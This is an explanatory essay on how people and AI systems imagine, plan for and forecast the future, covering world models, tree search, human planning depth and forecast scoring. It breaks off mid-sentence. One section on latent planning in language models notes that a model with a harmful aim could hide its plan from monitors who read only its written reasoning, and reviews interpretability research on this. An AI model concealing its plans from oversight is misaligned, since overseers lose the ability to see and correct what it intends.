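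Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that a simple reminder of the past did little. In one of their 1994 experiments, about 30 per cent of students finished an assignment by the time they had predicted, compared with about 60 per cent of those who recalled earlier assignments and then described how the current one could follow the same course. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a more formal method that adjusts an estimate using the overruns recorded in a group of similar projects. Using records avoids the problem of faulty memory, but someone still has to decide which projects count as similar. The town can find plenty of sea walls that ran over budget, but few coasts that have already been through a fast rise in sea level.

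In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested it in 2010 with 178 people who reviewed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the reviewers were overconfident, but the researchers did not test whether the technique leads to better plans or more accurate forecasts.

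In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, and that placing it in the past made little difference in itself. They did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Advocates often misstate these findings as showing that imagining an event as already past makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it.

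A third approach is to construct several competing scenarios, as organisations do systematically in scenario planning. But Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues found in 2000 that people who wrote both optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for a task largely disregarded the pessimistic ones in predicting when they would finish. Asking for a long list of scenarios could also backfire. In an experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, people asked to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves less assertive than people asked to recall six, because twelve were hard to find. A planner who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may similarly conclude that failure is unlikely.

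Spending longer imagining the possibilities can also give rare ones too much weight. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to spend two minutes typing possible results of pairs of gambles, as if playing them repeatedly. The first result people typed showed no reliable bias, but over the whole two minutes they produced rare results too often and common ones not often enough. One pair offered a choice between a certain £2 and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of £101 and a 99 per cent chance of £1, which is also worth £2 on average. In the second experiment, 52 per cent preferred this gamble before the exercise and 70 per cent afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group that chose twice without the exercise, but in an earlier study where people repeated the same choices without it, they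 did not become more willing to take risks. A council that spends an afternoon imagining a fast rise in sea level should therefore write down its probabilities before it starts.

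## How AI systems learn to simulate what happens next

People imagine a future by putting together pieces of memory. Many AI agents do something similar with a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. Programmers can write the rules of chess into a chess computer, but nobody can write down complete rules for traffic or for a robot's grip on a wet cup, so agents in such settings have to learn their world models from experience or from recordings.

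### The parts of a world model

Suppose the town puts an AI agent in charge of the harbour's sluice gate. Each minute, the agent receives a camera image and a tide reading, then sets the gate. Its designers reward it for keeping the streets dry while letting boats through. The table describes the agent's world model in the notation of *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), with an added part that predicts rewards. Here, x is an observation, a is an action, r is a reward and t is the time step. A hat marks a prediction, and "~" means that the model draws a value at random, using learned probabilities.

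| Part | Notation | What it does at the sluice gate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | Keeps track of what has happened, such as how long the tide has been rising |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ given hₜ, xₜ) | Compresses the image and the tide reading into a short list of numbers, the state |
| Transition model | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ given hₜ) | Predicts that state before the new image arrives |
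| Reward model | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ given hₜ, zₜ) | Predicts the reward |
| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ given hₜ, zₜ) | Turns the state back into an image |

Researchers train these parts together on recorded experience, adjusting them to reduce a loss, which is a measure of their errors. For the Dreamer systems, the best-known agents of this kind, the loss is in outline:

loss = error in rebuilding x + error in predicting r + gap between ẑ and z

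The last term compares the state the transition model predicted before the image arrived with the state the encoder inferred afterward. As the gap between them shrinks, the model depends less on each new image and can start to run without any.

A run of this kind is a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps. It starts from a real observation, which the encoder turns into a state. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the loop repeats from the predicted state. Some agents use rollouts to plan. They compare several sequences of actions, carry out the beginning of the best one, and plan again from what they then observe. Others use rollouts as practice, training the policy to increase the imagined return:

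G = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ₕ + γᴴV

H is the number of steps in the rollout, γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and V is a learned estimate of the total reward after the rollout ends. Without V, a sluice agent with 15-minute rollouts would ignore a tide that peaks in an hour.

### From Ha and Schmidhuber to Dreamer 4

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a design that later systems followed. One network compressed images, a second predicted the next compressed state, and a small controller learned to act in the simulation those predictions produced. Danijar Hafner and colleagues then developed PlaNet and the Dreamer systems. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, reports that the second Dreamer reached human-level performance on Atari games and that the third trained stably in more than 150 environments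 without manual tuning. MuZero predicts only what it needs for planning, rather than predicting images.

The main test became finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes because they must first gather materials and make a series of tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human examples or lessons of increasing difficulty. It did so within 100 million steps of play. Outside a game, that much trial and error could wreck a robot or flood a harbour.

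Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without playing the actual game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then let its policy practise only inside that model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A rival agent, which started from a pretrained vision-language model and copied the human players, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4's policy was also slower and less successful before it practised in the world model, which is better evidence that the practice helped than the comparison with the rival agent.

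The researchers also asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside the simulated game. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's world model and 5 in Oasis, the best of the earlier models they tested. In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built would appear after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4 works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

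Most of the training video does not need a record of which keys the player pressed. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours had such records, the model gained at least 85 per cent as much accuracy as it did when all of them had. This matters outside games because the internet has a great deal of video, but very little of it comes with a record of anyone's actions.

### Models that generate video

Other developers aim first at realistic video. Google DeepMind's *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) turns a written prompt into a world that people can explore at 24 frames a second. Its successor, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), introduced in October 2026, has sound, better physics and more natural human movement. A user could ask for a harbour town, walk down to the quay and then type a prompt to add a storm.

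Such a model learns what the world looks like as it changes, but it has no reward model and no goal. The simulation responds only to an agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Generated worlds are also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues examined 163 systems and found only 6 that let another program look up the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulation runs. A planner could therefore get a convincing picture of a flooded street but have no way to find out how deep the water is.

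Generating pictures also takes a lot of computation when a planner must compare hundreds of futures. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, built a model that predicts only the compressed state and has no decoder. It takes actions described in words, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so the researchers could train one model on several kinds of robot and on ordinary video. Across five simulated tasks, it solved 72 per cent of problems on average, compared with 65 per cent for the best earlier method, which needed separate training for each kind of task. A video-generating model that they trained on the same data planned no better, needed six times the resources to train and took 13.9 times as long to plan.

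The two approaches are starting to merge. Dreamer 4 can show its predictions as video and also predicts rewards. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model

Many agents have no separate world model and go straight from observations to actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that this could be enough for intelligence, because the world is its own best model. But Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of actions and their consequences, so a language model that learns to predict text may learn how the world responds without anyone designing it to.

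In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a worn sluice gate shuts fully on 30 per cent of attempts. A researcher asks the agent either to press button A and then have the gate shut fully at most k times in the next 50 attempts, or to press button B and then have it shut fully more than k times. The first press commits the agent to that option. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so it presses B when k is small and A when k is large, switching near k = 15. The researcher can then divide 15 by 50 to estimate the gate's probability of shutting fully as 0.3, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a model.

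The estimate is only as good as the agent. Let P be the true probability of a transition, n the goal depth (the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in one goal) and d its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. Then:

error in the estimate of P ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))]

For an agent with n = 51 and d = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. When P is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. When P is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.021, which is twice the probability itself. If the gate jams once in every hundred closings, the agent could meet this standard while its choices implied that the gate never jams, or that it jams three times as often as it does. To guarantee an estimate within half a percentage point, the agent would have to be equally reliable at goals with about 880 sub-goals.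 Agents can therefore be broadly competent without learning how likely rare events are, even though a rare event, such as the gate jamming, may flood the town.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two possible actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, must see the full state, and must always choose the same action in the same circumstances. A real coast breaks several of these conditions, since the odds of a flood change as the sea rises and nobody can return to the state before a street washed away.

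Agents that aim only at the result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. They also tested agents that fell short of the theorem's standard, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models of the environment, and the average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

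*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With 50 attempts and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.12 when P is 0.5, and about 0.05 when P is 0.01. Cifuentes notes that, oddly, the goals must concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing useful could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world.

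Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that the agent's choices contain the information. The agent may never run a rollout.

### Errors that grow with every step

When an agent runs a rollout, it feeds each prediction into the next, so mistakes build up. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, the chance that it is still right after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent.

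For quantities such as position or water level, what matters is whether the world magnifies a small error or corrects it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough limit for the total error after H steps:

total error ≈ e × Lᴴ / (L − 1)

Here e is the largest error the model makes in one step, and L is the most that a step can multiply an existing error. The formula requires L to be above 1. If L is 1.1, the limit on the error after 50 steps is more than 1,100 times the one-step error. If L is below 1, old errors fade. If a sluice model's predicted water level is off by a few centimetres, its predictions may be accurate again by the next tide, but if it wrongly predicts a broken gate, all its later predictions will be wrong.

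Errors in the predicted state also distort the predicted reward. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that the error in total reward can grow with the square of the number of steps, because each reward depends on a predicted state that already contains errors from earlier steps. Doubling the length of a plan can therefore quadruple the error in its predicted total reward.

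Recent experiments have isolated the effect of feeding a model's predictions back in as input. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of small drones, compared a model's error when it ran on its own predictions with its error when it received the true state at every step. Error built up more slowly in a model that predicted compressed states than in the comparison model. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in the state of a text-based world model. The false fact persisted when the model predicted one step at a time, but faded when the model reasoned its way to the distant state without feeding predictions back in.

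Generated video also drifts. According to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, but the model retains specific changes for a minute at most. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports a two-minute limit for Genie 4, double its predecessor's.

Shorter rollouts drift less, but they may end before anything useful happens. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that robot policies improved as their imagined rollouts grew longer, within the range tested. Longer rollouts probably helped because they more often reached a success that the policy could learn from.

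### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A world model can be accurate on average and still lead a planner to choose a bad plan, because the planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 possible plans would work. The model correctly predicts success for those 10 but also predicts it for 2 per cent of the 990 that would fail, which is about 20 plans. Its predictions are correct for about 98 per cent of all plans, yet two thirds of the plans it predicts will succeed would fail. The sluice agent might rate slamming the gate shut in one second as the best plan because nobody had tried it and the recordings contained no broken gates.

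*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often a planner's chosen actions worked as it searched for longer. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new ones similar to those, and repeated the process. The researchers carried out its current plan after every round. The plan worked on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted result kept improving. Every plan covered the same 25 actions, so the decline came from more rounds of searching rather than planning further ahead.

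By the thirtieth round, the planner was failing 52 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point. Faulty position labels in the training data contributed to this, so the figure may be lower for models trained on cleaner data. But other models had the problem too. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven failed between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had previously solved, while the other six failed at most 8 per cent. The model's score for a plan, based on its own predictions, was barely better than chance at separating the failures from the successes.

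*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies for which one does better in reality and the other does better in the model. A flood model would be exploitable if it ranked a low wall above a staged wall when the staged wall would do better in reality. The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or ranks them all equally. A planner may still not find a reversal, and the loss may be small if it does. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which no reversal can exceed a chosen size.

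Some planners seem to avoid the problem in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when an agent swung up a two-part pendulum, probably because the agent looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. This result comes from 30 test runs of a single task. Tian and colleagues tested a planner that replanned while moving a cube with a robot arm. It succeeded on 70 per cent of problems, and on 81 per cent when they also penalised plans whose actions did not match the predicted states, so replanning alone had not removed all the bad plans.

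## How far ahead people and machines look before acting

A planner that can choose among 30 actions at each of six steps faces 30⁶ possible sequences, or 729 million. A seventh step brings the total to almost 22 billion. So even a planner whose world model predicts the result of every action correctly cannot try every sequence.

The possible sequences form a tree, with a branch for each action at each step, and every planner has to leave out part of it. It can reduce its planning depth, the number of steps ahead it considers before acting. Looking only two steps ahead leaves 900 sequences, but the planner must then guess how good things will be after the second step. It can also consider fewer actions. Three actions at each of six steps make 729 sequences, but the best action may not be among the three.

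### How machines search the tree

Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers developed in 2006 and first used for the board game Go, spends most of its effort on the branches that have done best so far. Before each move, the program repeats four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Selection: it starts from the current situation and follows the most promising branches until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
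2. Expansion: it adds a branch for an action that it has not yet tried there.
3. Simulation: it plays on from that point, in the original version by choosing moves at random, and records the result.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the running average of every branch it passed through.

In the selection step, the program picks the action with the highest score on a formula such as:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a))

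Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, n(a) is the number of runs that tried a, and N is the number of runs that have passed through this point. The second term is a bonus for actions the program has seldom tried, and c sets its size.

Suppose the agent that controls the town's sluice gate has made 100 runs. Results range from 0 (flooded streets) to 1 (dry streets and free passage for boats), and c is 0.5.

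| Gate setting | Runs | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Half shut | 30 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Shut | 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The next run tries shutting the gate, even though that has the worst average, because ten runs are weak evidence. If the run ends in a flood and scores 0, the score for shutting the gate falls to 0.73 and the search goes back to leaving it open. When time runs out, the program usually takes the action it has tried most often. The search ends up looking much further ahead along the good branches than along the others.

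Random play is a poor guide to who is winning a game of chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, instead used a neural network to estimate the value of a position and suggest moves worth exploring. It still needed the rules of the game to work out where each move would lead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model and used it to search. For each action MuZero considered, the model predicted the next internal state, the reward, the eventual result and which actions to try next. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

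Tree search is harder to apply to a robot arm, which can move by any amount in any direction. Planners for such machines often generate whole sequences of actions at random and refine them instead, replanning as the machine moves so that an early mistake doesn't ruin the later actions.

This method can fail even when the model is perfect, because the planner may not try a sequence that works. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced a planner's learned predictions with the true behaviour of the simulated world. Success at moving a cube rose from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent, while success at getting from one room to another went from 87.7 to 85.5 per cent. In 213 of the 226 failures, none of the candidate sequences at either of the recorded planning points would have reached the goal.

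This is unsurprising, because if one sequence in 10,000 reaches the goal, a random sample of 300 has about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Later rounds help only if the early candidates lead towards the goal. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite problem, in which the planner searched so long that it found plans that worked only in the model.

Gao and colleagues then trained a second network on recorded demonstrations to recognise promising actions, and started the search near a demonstration that resembled the current problem. With the learned model, success rose to 94.7 per cent with the cube and 99.2 per cent in the two rooms, but success on a jointed-arm task rose by only 0.7 percentage points. The researchers kept the number of candidates fixed, so a planner that considered more candidates might have succeeded without demonstrations.

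### Where people stop looking

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied how people narrow down the sequences of moves they consider when planning. Forty-six volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons at each step. Each move brought a known gain or loss, and the volunteers had to try to get the highest total over two to eight moves, which meant choosing among 4 to 256 sequences. In half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out.

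The volunteers were in three groups, which differed only in the size of the largest loss (140, 100 or 70). The largest gain was always 140. In the group with losses of 140, volunteers could always avoid the large loss by choosing another path that was just as good. In the group with losses of 70, avoiding the large loss often meant missing a larger gain that came after it. Yet volunteers in all three groups were about equally likely to stop thinking about a path once they reached a large loss.

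Suppose a path starts with a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140, for a total of +70. Someone who looks past the loss only 40 per cent of the time will value the path at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 on average, so they will often reject it.

The evidence that volunteers tended to stop examining a sequence after a large loss comes from comparing statistical models of their choices. A model in which they examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of their choices. The best model, which included a higher chance of stopping after a large loss and a pull towards boxes that had paid well in the past, predicted 91 per cent. By its estimates, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. Volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the evidence that they stopped early remained after the researchers allowed for this.

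People could overcome the habit of not looking past a large loss when the problem was small. With only three moves to plan, volunteers in the group with losses of 70 accepted the loss to reach the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss. Similarly, if moving a town's lowest streets inland would bring a huge compensation bill early on, councillors may stop looking ahead at that point and never consider the decades of flooding the move would prevent.

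Practice seems to help people look further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is quick to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves and measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play the program found, counting both players' moves.

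Thirty people played a board game over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features of the board. Their playing strength, measured by Elo rating, rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The players did not become better at judging which features mattered. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same increase in depth over 100 games. These users began with poorer judgement of which features mattered, and their judgement also improved.

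The estimated depths, between four and six moves, are probably too high to take literally. They exceed what players reported, and the program often kept searching after its decision had stopped changing. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice. In another experiment, giving players 20 seconds per move instead of 5 increased their estimated depth but not their playing strength, possibly because they also overlooked more features, by the program's estimates.

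People who are new to a game seem to look much less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and a selection of 40 unfamiliar board games, once each. The researchers compared a model that looked one move ahead with one that looked about five moves ahead and judged positions in a more sophisticated way. The one-move model fit people's moves best in 37 of the 41 games. On average, it gave the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. Deeper models did about as well near the end of a game, when fewer moves remain to consider.

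The one-move model ran almost 40,000 times faster than Monte Carlo tree search, and its estimates of which player a game favoured still agreed fairly well with the mathematically correct answers. But all the unfamiliar games were variations on getting pieces in a row, so the players had some idea of what to look for. People facing an entirely new kind of problem may search differently.

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched most of their first attempts looked ahead only the minimum number of steps required. Chess players also spend more time on a move when further thought is worth more, according to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects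 the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025). How far ahead a person plans therefore depends on their experience, the problem and what more thinking is likely to gain.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Recordings from rats offer a more direct view of which futures a brain considers. Certain cells in the hippocampus, which also helps people imagine scenes, fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, the cells for a whole path often fire in quick succession, a pattern neuroscientists call replay. The sequence may run forward towards a goal, backward from a reward, or through a place far from the rat.

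One theory explains these patterns as a way of choosing what to rehearse. A rat can't replay everything, so it should favour the memories that will most improve its later choices:

value of replaying a place = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the rat would collect on each visit to a place if the replay led it to choose better there. Need is the number of times the rat expects to visit, with sooner visits counting for more. If replaying one junction would earn two extra food pellets per visit, and the rat expects to pass it five times, that replay is worth 10 pellets. Replaying a remote corner might earn six extra pellets per visit, but if the rat has only an even chance of going back, that replay is worth 3.

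The theory predicts forward replay before a run, because the rat needs memories of the places ahead of it. It predicts backward replay after an unexpected reward, because the rat gains most by linking that reward to the steps that led there. Recordings from rats running along a track show both patterns. In computer simulations, an agent that replayed memories in this order needed fewer attempts to learn to find rewards efficiently than one that replayed them at random or not at all. The theory identifies which memories would be most useful to replay, but it does not explain how a brain could find them without first calculating how useful each one would be.

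Brain recordings from people give some support to the link between replay and planning. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more replay of possible paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After the choice, people replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which looks more like a way to preserve memories. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) reports that replay in rats resembled the imagined rollouts of an artificial network that had learned to plan.

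Other researchers doubt that replay serves immediate decisions. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) attributes many of the same patterns to the strengthening and reorganising of memories, and cites experiments in which animals' replay did not match the paths they preferred. The human results suggest that replay can support both memory and immediate decisions. But a memory reactivated for storage could still influence a later choice, so an animal that replays a path before taking it isn't necessarily comparing plans.

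### Written reasoning and hidden plans

Before answering, a language model can plan in text that people can read, writing out several options, following each one for a few steps and rejecting the bad ones. A model might also plan inside the network, by choosing something to write later and then picking words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Latent planning matters for safety because a model with a harmful aim could hide its plan from someone who monitors only its written reasoning.

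The best-known evidence that language models plan ahead comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. When they altered this activity, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. The model had therefore chosen its rhyme in advance and written the line to end with it.

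Many other studies only check whether a future word can be read from a network's internal activity. They train a small program, called a probe, to read it and treat success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. They therefore set two conditions for latent planning. The model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to write that word, and must also cause it to write something earlier that prepares for the word.

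Researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In one test, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, it must already represent the coming word, "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the activity that represented the coming noun made "an" less likely where a model had been right. Amplifying that activity fivefold made "an" more likely where a model had been wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These middle-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

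In the couplets, by contrast, the models usually began the second line with little planning, then used the sound of the first line to find a rhyme near the end. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activity representing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the altered words before the rhyme did not make it more likely. With the change still in place, the model found the new rhyme about as often after the words it had originally written as after the words it wrote with the change. The larger models did sometimes prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

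### Where the plan is and how far it reaches

Other researchers have tried to locate these plans. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, across many models, changing a model's internal activity could change a later rhyme or the answer to a question. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined activity at the line break in a couplet, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe there could recover information about the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

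Only Google's Gemma-3-27B responded strongly. At the most sensitive layer of the network, it switched to the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B hardly responded, and relied throughout on the last word of the first line. Gemma's figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Still, the contrast shows that a model can carry information about the future in one place without using it there, and that a larger model does not necessarily plan the way a smaller one does.

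How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' internal activity held information about more distant words when the task required it, but mostly about the next word when local grammar was enough. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not go on to write, although this doesn't show that they compared the alternatives.

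*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models while they reasoned in writing. One of the 12 tasks was to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a list. Until the model had counted the last digit, a probe could predict the answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance. After the last digit, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, the models scored close to chance. So on this task the models worked out the answer as they wrote, rather than reporting one they already had. On easier questions, a probe could sometimes roughly predict the answer near the start.

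The probe's failure shows that the model had not worked out the result in advance, but the model may still have planned the steps it would take. Someone who sets out to count a jar of coins has a plan before knowing the total.

Stories let researchers look for plans on a larger scale. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories, each with about 12 main events. Probes could predict the type of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead from a model's internal activity. But the story so far is often enough to guess what comes next, and the probes reliably beat predictors that used only the text for the next event alone. The researchers also tried to change how many social events a story contained by using what a probe had found, which worked in one model but not in Gemma, whose future events the probes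 had predicted best.

These models are Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from 2024, and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their limits are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model learns to predict existing text, it receives the correct next word even after a mistake, so it loses little by failing to plan. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from whatever it wrote, so this kind of training may encourage planning more. They have not tested this idea, but if it is right, newer models, which developers train heavily in this way, could look further ahead than the models in these experiments.

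## How accurately people and AI put probabilities on future events

On the earlier figures, the low wall is the town's best choice only if the chance of a fast rise in sea level is below about 17 per cent. Before relying on an estimate of that chance, the council should find out how accurate its source's past probabilities have been. A single forecast can't show this, because an event with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happens. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with what happened.

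### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. They also need discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The most common measure, the Brier score, reflects both:

Brier score = (f − y)²

Here f is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

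Suppose 20 of the next 100 high tides flood the harbour street. One forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of flooding before every tide. Another gives 70 per cent before 20 of the tides, 14 of which cause floods, and 7.5 per cent before the other 80, six of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, about 0.10 compared with 0.16 (lower is better), because only the second separates higher-risk tides from lower-risk ones.

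If the true chance of an event is p, the score that a forecaster can expect is:

expected score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term disappears only when f equals p, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. It also shrinks quickly as f approaches p, so forecasting 20 per cent when the true chance is 10 per cent adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Yet that error would lead the council to build the staged wall instead of the low one, so a forecaster with an excellent average score can still be too inaccurate for a particular decision.

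### How the best human forecasters work

Superforecasters are people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues identified the first ones in a competition that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, according to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

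Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and adjust it a little for the case in front of them. This helps them avoid some of the errors that come from judging how likely a future is by how easily they can imagine it. They also revise their forecasts as news arrives and discuss them with others. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also says that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market forecasts swung towards an end to American interest rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose this example itself.

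Expert knowledge of a subject does not necessarily make people's forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

### How an AI system makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are general language models inside a program that guides them through research. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (2026), describe the system built by the company Cassi. Asked whether a port will close this year, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

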